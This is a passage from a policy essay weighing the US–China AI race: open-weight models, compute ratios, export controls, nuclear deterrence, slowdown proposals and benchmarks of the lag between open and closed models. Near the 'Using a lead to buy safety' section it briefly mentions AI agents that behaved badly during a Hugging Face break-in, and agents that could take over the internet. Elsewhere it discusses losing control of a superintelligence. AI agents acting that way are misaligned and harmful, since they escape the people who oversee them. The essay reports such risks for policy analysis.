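- Free models create demand for things China sells, including cloud services, solar panels and other energy equipment.

The last reason fits Alibaba best. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models increase demand for computing, which Alibaba's cloud business sells. A start-up like Moonshot AI has no large cloud business, so it needs other reasons. In March 2024, before Moonshot published its Kimi models, its founder, Yang Zhilin, said that if he had a leading model, making it open would "very likely be irrational", and that laggards were the ones who might do it. In 2025, after the company had changed course, he said that openness helped it find customers who would build specialised products on its model. Tech Policy Press adds that publicity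 helps start-ups attract investors and staff.

A more disputed explanation for China's open models is that the country has too few chips. A company that can't serve millions of users loses little by letting them run the model themselves. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, call Chinese support for open weights a deliberate response to constraints, including a shortage of compute. They add that open models give Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their chips for. Kotasthane and colleagues reject the shortage explanation. Alibaba has the most computing power of any Chinese cloud company and publishes the most models, while some start-ups with few chips tried to keep theirs closed. Chinese cloud providers have also had spare capacity for inference.

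This is a good argument against the chip shortage as a general explanation, but a start-up like Moonshot may still publish its model because it has few chips. Alibaba has a cloud business, which can profit from free models even when it has plenty. If companies publish mainly because they are behind, as Yang suggested in 2024, they may stop once they catch up. Kotasthane and colleagues expect Beijing to begin restricting the most capable models around late 2028.

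### Winning on training and losing on distribution

Some people in Washington worry that the United States could keep making the best models while the rest of the world builds on Chinese ones. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (CSIS) that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress, because of both industry constraints and government policy. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society, the technology executive Graylin questions the belief behind much American policy that whoever builds AGI first wins a permanent advantage.

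A country can lead in training and trail in distribution, but it isn't clear that the United States was trailing in distribution when Luong wrote in March 2026. Chinese models led in downloads of open weights, while American products led in almost every kind of finished application. Microsoft estimated that 28.3% of people in the United States used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 16.3% in China, though its data on China were less complete. American services received 93% of visits to the leading American and Chinese chatbot sites in August 2025. These figures predate Kimi K3, and website visits don't include use by companies that run a model on their own servers. Even so, they fit Ding's expectation that the United States would be better at putting AI to use.

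Diffusion theory also implies that Americans can worry less about who made a model. When an American company builds a product on Qwen, most of the gain may go to that company and its customers. If wide use makes a country strong, cheap Chinese models make the United States stronger too, as long as its businesses use them well. American laboratories that hoped to sell those businesses more expensive models would lose sales. Sacks has accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to remove their open competitors. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered adding several more Chinese laboratories to its blacklist in 2025.

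Those who put more weight on leading reply that cheap models depend on expensive ones. If Chinese laboratories learn from American models through distillation, their widely used models rely on research that someone else paid for. Chan agrees that distillation is a problem, but thinks the gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models is too small for distillation alone to explain, and also credits Chinese talent and investment. Even if cheap models do depend on frontier research, it follows only that somebody has to do that research, not that whoever does it will get most of the benefit.

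Beijing's AI strategy also goes beyond diffusion. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* points out that China's latest Five-Year Plan treats AGI as a separate track from general-purpose large models. More and more Chinese scientists see self-improving AI as a promising route to AGI, though they generally don't expect the rapid, software-driven intelligence explosion that many in Silicon Valley do.

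## The case that computing capacity counts for more than either

Every token a model produces takes time on a chip, so a country's supply of chips limits how much AI it can use, however good or cheap its models are. Some people think this limit matters more than a lead of a few months or a low price. A rival can steal, distil or download a model, but it has to buy or build its own data centres. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) adds that chips come from a narrow supply chain, so governments can control them more easily than know-how.

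*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published in October by the research organisation Forethought, makes the argument in most detail. Parrack assumes that slowing AI development would be good for safety, and asks whether the United States could slow down and still compete with China. Parrack concludes that it could, because its lead of several years in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in research. In Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the think tank AEI also treats compute as a factor in the balance of power, alongside the quality and adoption of models.

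### From nine times the compute to seventeen

Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Many companies split each country's chips, so comparing individual laboratories is more useful for research. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart.

That doesn't make its research 3.5 times as fast. Some experiments can't start until others have finished, and when a laboratory runs many at once, some turn out to be redundant. Parrack estimates that research goes about 1.9 times as fast if the two laboratories' models are equally capable, which is roughly the square root of 3.5. If speed grows with the square root of compute, a laboratory needs four times the compute to double its speed and nine times to triple it.

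The other use of compute is deployment, which means running finished models. If China's total compute is 1 unit, America's is 9. If China uses half of its compute for research, it has 0.5 units left for deployment. If the United States uses the same amount for research, it has 8.5 units left. So the United States could do as much research as China and still run 17 times as much AI.

However, 0.5 out of 9 is less than 6% of American compute, and the leading laboratories probably devote a far larger share to research. In an illustrative example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a laboratory uses 64% of its compute for research on more capable models and 19% for serving customers. Many American chips don't belong to laboratories, but if the whole country divided its compute this way, it would have 1.7 left for customers, or about 3.4 times China's 0.5. The American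 advantage would approach 17 to 1 only if the country's companies did much less research than they could, which is the policy Parrack defends.

### What this does to the other two views

A low price per token helps a country only if it has the chips to produce the tokens. Suppose Chinese companies charge half as much as American ones because they accept lower profits. If each token takes the same amount of computing in both countries, China can still produce only a ninth as many. If the price is low because the model is more efficient, China can produce more tokens with the same chips. A Chinese model that needed a third as much computing per token would narrow the gap from ninefold to threefold.

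Open weights partly get around the shortage. When an Indian company runs Kimi on servers in India, it uses no Chinese chips, so Chinese models can spread abroad even if China has little compute to spare. But whoever owns the servers earns the money for running the models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that too little compute limits China's influence abroad, because China can supply fewer AI services to other countries and can't export advanced chips to them.

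Parrack thinks the United States would have a large advantage even without a lead of a few months. If both countries' models were equally good, it could still run nine times as many AI workers as China, enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker and outnumber China everywhere else. Numbers may count for less in hacking than this suggests, since an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defenders missed.

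Parrack also allows for diminishing returns in research but mostly measures deployment by the number of workers. This is fair for separate jobs, such as answering a million customers, because one AI doesn't have to wait for another. But it overstates how much extra workers speed up a single large project. If the square-root rule applied there too, 17 times as many workers would do the work only about four times as fast.

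The value of extra compute also depends on what it is used for. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to accept models one to two years behind America's and get ahead on applications. If American AI mostly answers questions in a data centre while China's weaker AI runs factories and drones, China might get more out of far fewer chips. This is close to Ding's argument about diffusion, and the nine-to-one ratio does not rule it out.

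It is much less clear how large a lead in model quality the extra compute gives. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, while Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts it at about seven months. Egan reports that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 27 months to match it, and a laboratory with the smaller disadvantage in Parrack's comparison would need about 14. The best Chinese models are much less far behind, which suggests that Chinese laboratories make up much of the difference by copying or distilling. This supports Parrack's view that a lead in models is fragile, and is a reason to doubt that faster research will give the United States a lasting lead unless its laboratories get much better at keeping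 secrets.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the American advantage in compute range from 2.3 to 1 to more than 100 to 1, mainly because they measure different things. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates each country's share of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang gives a figure for total compute in November 2026. The estimate Anthropic cites assumes the United States makes it harder for China to use American compute, so it describes what that policy might achieve.

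Other figures cover only new chips. Astral Codex Ten uses projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of what each country would add in 2026. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, uses the Institute for Progress's estimates of chip production, which compare the United States with Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) uses a much broader measure, the power capacity of every kind of data centre, including those that run no AI.

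| Source | United States to China | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Everlyn and colleagues | 2.3 to 1 | Power capacity of all data centres, end of 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | 5 to 1 | Advanced AI chips, 2024 |
| RAND | 6.4 to 1 | Total compute, 2025 |
| Freedom Frequency | 7 to 1 | Total compute, November 2026 |
| Parrack | 9 to 1 | AI compute, October 2026 |
| Anthropic | 11 to 1 | Future compute, if the US tightens its controls |
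| Astral Codex Ten | 10 to 1, or 31 to 1 without smuggling | Compute added in 2026 |
| Feith | 43 to 1 up to 111 to 1 | AI chips made in 2026, with Huawei standing for China |

A country's total compute changes more slowly than its purchases. Suppose the United States starts with 75 units of compute and China with 15, a ratio of 5 to 1. In each of the next two years, the United States doubles its total, and China adds a tenth as much compute as the United States adds. By the end, the United States has 300 units and China has 37.5, a ratio of 8 to 1. So the older estimates of 5 or 6 to 1 are compatible with Parrack's 9 to 1. The AI Futures Project itself, however, expected the ratio to stay about the same through 2027.

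Feith's figures give the highest ratio because they leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy or smuggle. They are useful for judging how China would do with only its own chips, but not how much compute it has now.

### If China pools its chips

National totals matter less for research if one country concentrates its chips and the other doesn't. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about 15% of the world's advanced chips, while OpenAI had 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. China as a whole had 15%. If China put two-thirds of its chips into one national project, that project would have 10% of the world's total. The AI Futures Project forecasts that the leading American company will have 15–20% by then, so it would have only 1.5 to 2 times as many chips as the Chinese project. Under the square-root rule, its research would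 go 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

But pooling would leave China with only 5% of the world's advanced chips for its businesses, its army and its customers abroad. China could therefore reduce the American advantage in research only by increasing the one in deployment.

China might also try to make up for a shortage of chips with more researchers. The AI Futures Project thinks this would help little, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In its model, 1,000 times as many researchers, all as good as the best people working today, make progress only 25 times as fast if they share the same chips. But if returns diminished at that rate throughout, just four times as many researchers would make progress about 1.9 times as fast, which is enough to cancel the advantage Parrack gives the American laboratory. The AI Futures Project doubts that China has such an advantage in talent, since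 American companies recruit from all over the world.

### If export controls fail

The American advantage depends heavily on policy, because much of China's compute comes from American chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. In 2024 Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, mostly versions it had weakened to comply with export controls. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its own.

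Chinese companies already get some access to advanced chips despite the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Chinese companies have also rented chips in foreign data centres. Astral Codex Ten reports a projection that if the United States let Nvidia sell China its advanced chips, the American compute advantage would fall to about 2 to 1. In Parrack's calculation, if China again spent half its compute on research and the United States spent the same amount, the United States would then have 1.5 units left to China's 0.5. It could run 3 times as much AI as China, instead of 17 times.

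Money would limit how far China could catch up even without export controls. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in one year, while Alibaba plans to spend a little over $53 billion over three years. But Egan quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money has never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

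TSMC makes most of the world's best chips in Taiwan. A Chinese invasion of the island would make any forecast of the ratio unreliable, and a reader of *Why America Wins* was surprised that its scenario left one out.

### Electricity and Chinese chips

The Institute for Progress, which favours strict chip controls, acknowledges that China has several times America's generating capacity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report that building new power supplies could help China narrow the gap in AI. New data centres in the United States may have to wait for a grid connection, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends powering them with solar microgrids and wind farms in the meantime.

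For now, electricity is a smaller problem for China than chips, and extra electricity does little to make up for a shortage of chips. Plentiful power does let China use less efficient hardware, such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, which by Blablová and Rahman's figures does about half as much computing per unit of electricity as Nvidia's B200.

Counting chips also hides differences in quality. Nvidia's B200 is about three times as fast as Huawei's 910C, and its advantage is larger in training, when thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. Huawei's connections between chips carry less than half as much data as Nvidia's, and developers complain that Huawei's software crashes. These problems matter less for running models, and ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for that and keep their Nvidia chips for training. More Huawei chips would therefore help China first with deployment,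 where Parrack thinks the American advantage is largest.

Most forecasts suggest that China won't have enough AI chips any time soon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and projects that they will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. An analysis that Anthropic cites projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period. For example, the percentage would halve if Huawei's output grew by half while Nvidia's tripled. An expert in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* expects no Chinese chip to match Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, until late 2027.

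Finished data centres show a similar gap. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

The gap in chip speed has narrowed over the longer term. Blablová and Rahman found that Western chips were about ten times as fast as Chinese ones in 2018 but only three times as fast by 2025, so the forecasts of a widening gap assume that this trend will reverse. It might, because making advanced chips takes equipment that China can't freely buy, and fewer than half of the chips from its leading manufacturer, SMIC, reportedly work, compared with 90% of TSMC's. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that China was "right behind us" in chips, but he was lobbying to sell Nvidia's chips there.

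The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing its export controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well and extends them to chipmaking equipment. The project thinks the American advantage will last long enough because it expects AI to start rapidly improving itself in 2027 or 2028. It concedes that China will be in a strong position if that doesn't happen until the 2030s.

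## The case that no lead will be decisive enough to race for

A country could be well ahead in models or chips and still have little to gain from racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define racing as developing AI mainly in order to reach AGI before anyone else. A racing country avoids anything that might slow it down and tries to slow its competitors. They argue that racing is in no country's interest, including the likely winner's. They set morality aside, so the argument should apply even to a government that cares only about its own security.

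### Rivals who are only slightly behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that whether AI gives a country a decisive strategic advantage may depend on how far ahead of its rivals the country is. If AI capability were divided into numbered levels, with today's models at level 1, a country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. AI that could defeat any army of today might be of limited use against an opponent whose AI is almost as good. People who want to race tend to assume instead that at some level, AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone who hasn't reached it, including a rival just one level lower.

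They give several reasons to expect rivals to stay close. Followers can distil the leader's models or steal them. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies are at about level 2 or 3. Only the highest level can keep out a well-resourced state that has made the theft a top priority, and no company is likely to get there within a few months. Slow progress in robotics would also delay the manufacture of new weapons.

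The argument is weakest if AI progress becomes much faster. Suppose each new level takes four months and the follower is one level, or four months, behind. The leader's AI then takes over all the research and reaches a new level every week. When the follower reaches the same point four months later, the leader is about 17 levels ahead, which is more than the gap between level 30 and level 15. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think an acceleration like this is the most plausible way for one state to dominate the others.

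Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an intelligence explosion would make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. That is a reason not to start an explosion, but it doesn't show that rivals would keep up. Theft is a better argument that they would, because a spy who copied the leader's model every week would keep the gap small. The spy's government would still need enough chips to run the copies, though.

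### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a decisive advantage over a nuclear power must include the ability to prevent nuclear retaliation. The United States might win an all-out war with China, but it won't start one in which it could lose a major city. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani made a similar case on the 80,000 Hours podcast. According to a summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the United States is 15 times as wealthy as Russia but can't dictate to it, because Russia can credibly threaten a nuclear response.

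Rodriguez, who interviewed them, lists three ways to remove that threat: destroying all of the rival's weapons in a first strike, disabling the networks its leaders would use to order a launch, and shooting down its missiles. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, divides the task into six requirements. The attacker must:

- stop the defender from launching as soon as its sensors detect the attack;
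- find and destroy all of its nuclear submarines within minutes;
- find and destroy its mobile launchers;
- hit its hardened silos almost directly;
- shoot down any missiles that survive;
- overcome the reluctance of its own leaders to use nuclear weapons at all.

The attacker has to prevent an early launch and destroy the other side's submarines, mobile launchers and silos. If it has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of these four tasks, and the chances are independent, it will succeed at all four only 81% of the time. Missile defence might stop the remaining weapons, but a single submarine can carry hundreds of warheads, and few leaders would accept a nearly one-in-five chance of having to rely on that defence. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that a large technological lead might make such a strike possible but not certain enough to justify the risk.

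Pimpale still thinks a large AI lead could endanger nuclear deterrence. In his view, a disarming strike has been too expensive, not physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, an attacker must spend $10 billion to counter 1,000 missiles that cost the defender $1 billion. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, and the defender had no such AI, the attacker would need only $100 million. It could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, radar satellites that detect submarine wakes, and underwater drones that follow the submarines. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads, which he estimates might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands. Leaders might then be less reluctant to order one.

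A saving that large is hard to get from Pimpale's own figures. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up 50% to 70% of spending. Even if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this. A sensor that detects which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Defenders can also adapt. The political scientist James Fearon thinks they could use countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

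A lead of a few months is probably too short for Pimpale's plan. He expects the savings by the mid-2030s, and the attacker would then need time to build and launch everything. A rival six months behind would get the same cheap engineering six months later and could use it to build more missiles. The attacker would need a lead of years, or an intelligence explosion that turned a lead of months into a huge gap in ability.

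A shorter lead could still be very valuable, because a rival probably wouldn't risk nuclear war to stop the leader from stealing its secrets or ruining its export industries.

### Rivals who attack before it is too late

Hendrycks and colleagues, who warned that China might sabotage an American crash programme, expect any state to do the same if a rival bids for dominance through AI. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by secretly spoiling a rival model's training, then turn to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every state expects this, none should bid for dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and is able to disrupt it.

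Katzke and Futerman put the problem to the United States as a dilemma. If Chinese spies can get into an American superintelligence project, China can keep up, and racing gains little. If they can't, China may attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- China doesn't realise how important superintelligence is. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
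- China can't tell how close the project is to success. This is unlikely for something that needs so many chips and so much electricity.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is so close that the United States has no time to spare for safety.

This argument is in some tension with the two before it. If a lead wouldn't be decisive, a rival has much less reason to risk a war over it, but the rival might still do so if it believed the lead would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI. So talk of a decisive lead could be dangerous even if no such lead is possible.

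It is also unclear whether the threat of sabotage would work. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, so China might never see an obvious moment to act. The United States could rebuild a damaged data centre or move the training elsewhere. The US government also said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

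Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM relies on stopping a project early, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, rather than on retaliating afterwards. They would treat fully autonomous AI research as a red line. They say that most projections have such research taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. They add that deterrence can work without precise lines. No country has taken down the American power grid, even though nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke an American nuclear response.

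This deals with unclear red lines better than with the risk of escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI companies become very good at keeping out hackers and saboteurs, missiles will be the only threat left. They also expect sabotage to delay superintelligence rather than prevent it, because better chips and training methods would eventually let a country build it without huge data centres.

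### Winning the race without holding the power

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing make the risk of losing control of a superintelligence look worse, though they take no position on how likely a country is to lose control. If the system could defeat any army in the world, losing control of it would be a catastrophe for its makers too. And to get so far ahead of every rival, the system would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

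Even if people stayed in control of the system, that control might belong to very few of them. The company or officials running it would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. Katzke and Futerman think a successful American project would probably undermine the democracy it was supposed to protect.

A government may still build superintelligence despite these dangers if it expects a rival to go ahead anyway. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States will therefore build it. But if an agreement cut the chance of China going ahead to 5%, the United States would hold back.

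Both pairs of critics use game theory to describe this choice. The table gives Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustrative payoffs for one country, where higher numbers are better. The first column shows what they think supporters of racing believe, and the second shows their own view after allowing for the dangers and for doubts about a decisive advantage.

| What happens | Supporters of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
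|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race although both would be better off if neither did. In the second column, a country no longer gains anything by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better to race if its rival races. A country that saw any chance of its rival racing would therefore still do better to race, which is a problem for an argument against racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that the two choices are linked, because racing makes the rival more likely to race.

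Katzke and Futerman's payoffs create a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to hold back as long as the other does. Holding back is the better choice once a country thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. They therefore mainly emphasize inspections that would let each side check on the other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, whoever gets AGI first dominates so completely that the loser can't retaliate, so waiting makes nobody safer, and states don't become more cautious even if the possible disaster gets worse. But that result assumes that coming first is decisive, which the critics dispute.

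It also matters whether China is racing at all. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

### Using a lead to buy safety

By the autumn of 2026, the debate had shifted from whether to race to how much of its lead the United States could safely give up. In his September essay, Amodei cited the Hugging Face break-in and the speed of AI progress as reasons to slow down. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, and finally seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

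But according to Bauschard, Amodei also argues that democracies can slow only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects, because otherwise China could pull ahead and dominate them militarily. He kept to this view at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He proposes a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors.

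Amodei wants an extra year or two, but his limit makes that hard to get because the American lead is only a few months. To gain a year, the United States would need a longer lead, which is one reason Amodei wants to keep export controls, or China would have to slow down too. Parrack sees more room to slow down because the American lead in compute amounts to years.

The AI Futures Project thinks even a two-year lead would be far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the project the day after Amodei's essay, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is nowhere near that long, so the time would probably have to come from an international agreement. Lifland proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating.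 If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, which is much how Amodei would use the lead.

Lifland also estimates that Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day period, which would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up throughout. These estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. If they are roughly right, a developer with a lead of a few months could absorb the delay from Amodei's waiting period but not much more.

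An international agreement to slow down has some support inside the industry. The Institute for Progress reports that in July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. But the two governments have so far produced only a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a promise of more talks. An agreement would also need inspections strict enough for each side to trust.

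Others object to giving up any of the lead. President Trump responded to the September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open model that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan would hurt the United States on both counts. China already leads in open models, and slower American development would help it catch up at the frontier.

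How much a slowdown would help China depends on why China is close behind. If Chinese laboratories get much of their progress by distilling American models, they will slow down too, and each month of delay will shorten the American lead by less than a month. If they would make the same progress without distillation, each month of delay will shorten the lead by a full month.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it and preparing to go public. The industry-wide limits Amodei proposes could make it harder for competitors to overtake Anthropic, so Karpf doesn't want AI companies to regulate themselves. The Institute for Progress warns that a slowdown could also delay the economic growth that better AI might bring, and complains that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many policies.

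If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that a small gap isn't decisive, slowing down is less dangerous than either Amodei or Trump assumes. A United States that slowed too much and fell three months behind China would still have nuclear weapons and AI almost as good as China's. That would help little during an intelligence explosion, when three months could be a very large gap, but it would give the United States more room to slow down before one.

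## How large the gap is and what keeps it small

How much the United States can slow down depends on how far ahead it is. Estimates published in 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is close to comparing China with the United States, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. The two comparisons would give different results if Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their best models, as Anthropic thinks they have begun to do.

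### The measurements

Raschka calculated the lag of the main open releases since 2024, using Artificial Analysis's index for comparisons over time. On the day each model's weights came out, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag is the shortest of the five, but it is only a week shorter than Llama 3.1's was in 2024.

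Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May that, on its own index of general capability, the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag in hacking. In October, the best open model on its hacking index, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, was six to seven months behind.

Two government bodies also test how far Chinese models lag. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 matched an American model six months older overall and one four months older in hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute tested both Chinese models on hacking and put the lag at four to seven months.

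In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, the research firm SemiAnalysis (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. For each era, it ran tests typical of the time to measure how long open models took to match the era's first closed model. That time halved from each era to the next.

| Source | Lag | Method |
|---|---|---|
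| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64 days at release, 93 on December 3. Amazon Ergo: 175 at release, 177 on December 3 | Looks up when a closed model first reached the same score on one fixed index |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months on average | Looks back on an index that allows for the difficulty of each test |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Looks back on an index of hacking tests |
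| Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Fits trends to the length of task that models can complete |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Half as long in each era | Times how long open models take to match the first closed model of an era |
| CAISI, May 2026 | 8 months | Compares DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in five fields, partly on private tests |
| CAISI, July 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking | Does the same for GLM-5.2 |
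| AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months | Compares models on short hacking tasks and long simulated break-ins |

### Why they disagree

The measured size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. The day after Kimi K3 launched, the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, put the model 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's main index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 is good at, make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index. Similarly, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on that index, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, but six months behind on CAISI's tests. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, complains that a single number for the gap hides which abilities the open models have.

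Epoch and CAISI both combine test results using item response theory, a method from exam design. It assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty, using the values that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. In CAISI's version, the probability of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time, which is a better guide to what a customer or an army would notice than a gap of "eight months".

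Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, or accidentally train it on the questions. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and kept some private. On a public test of fixing software bugs, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result, but it would be hard to produce that contrast by picking favourable tests in advance.

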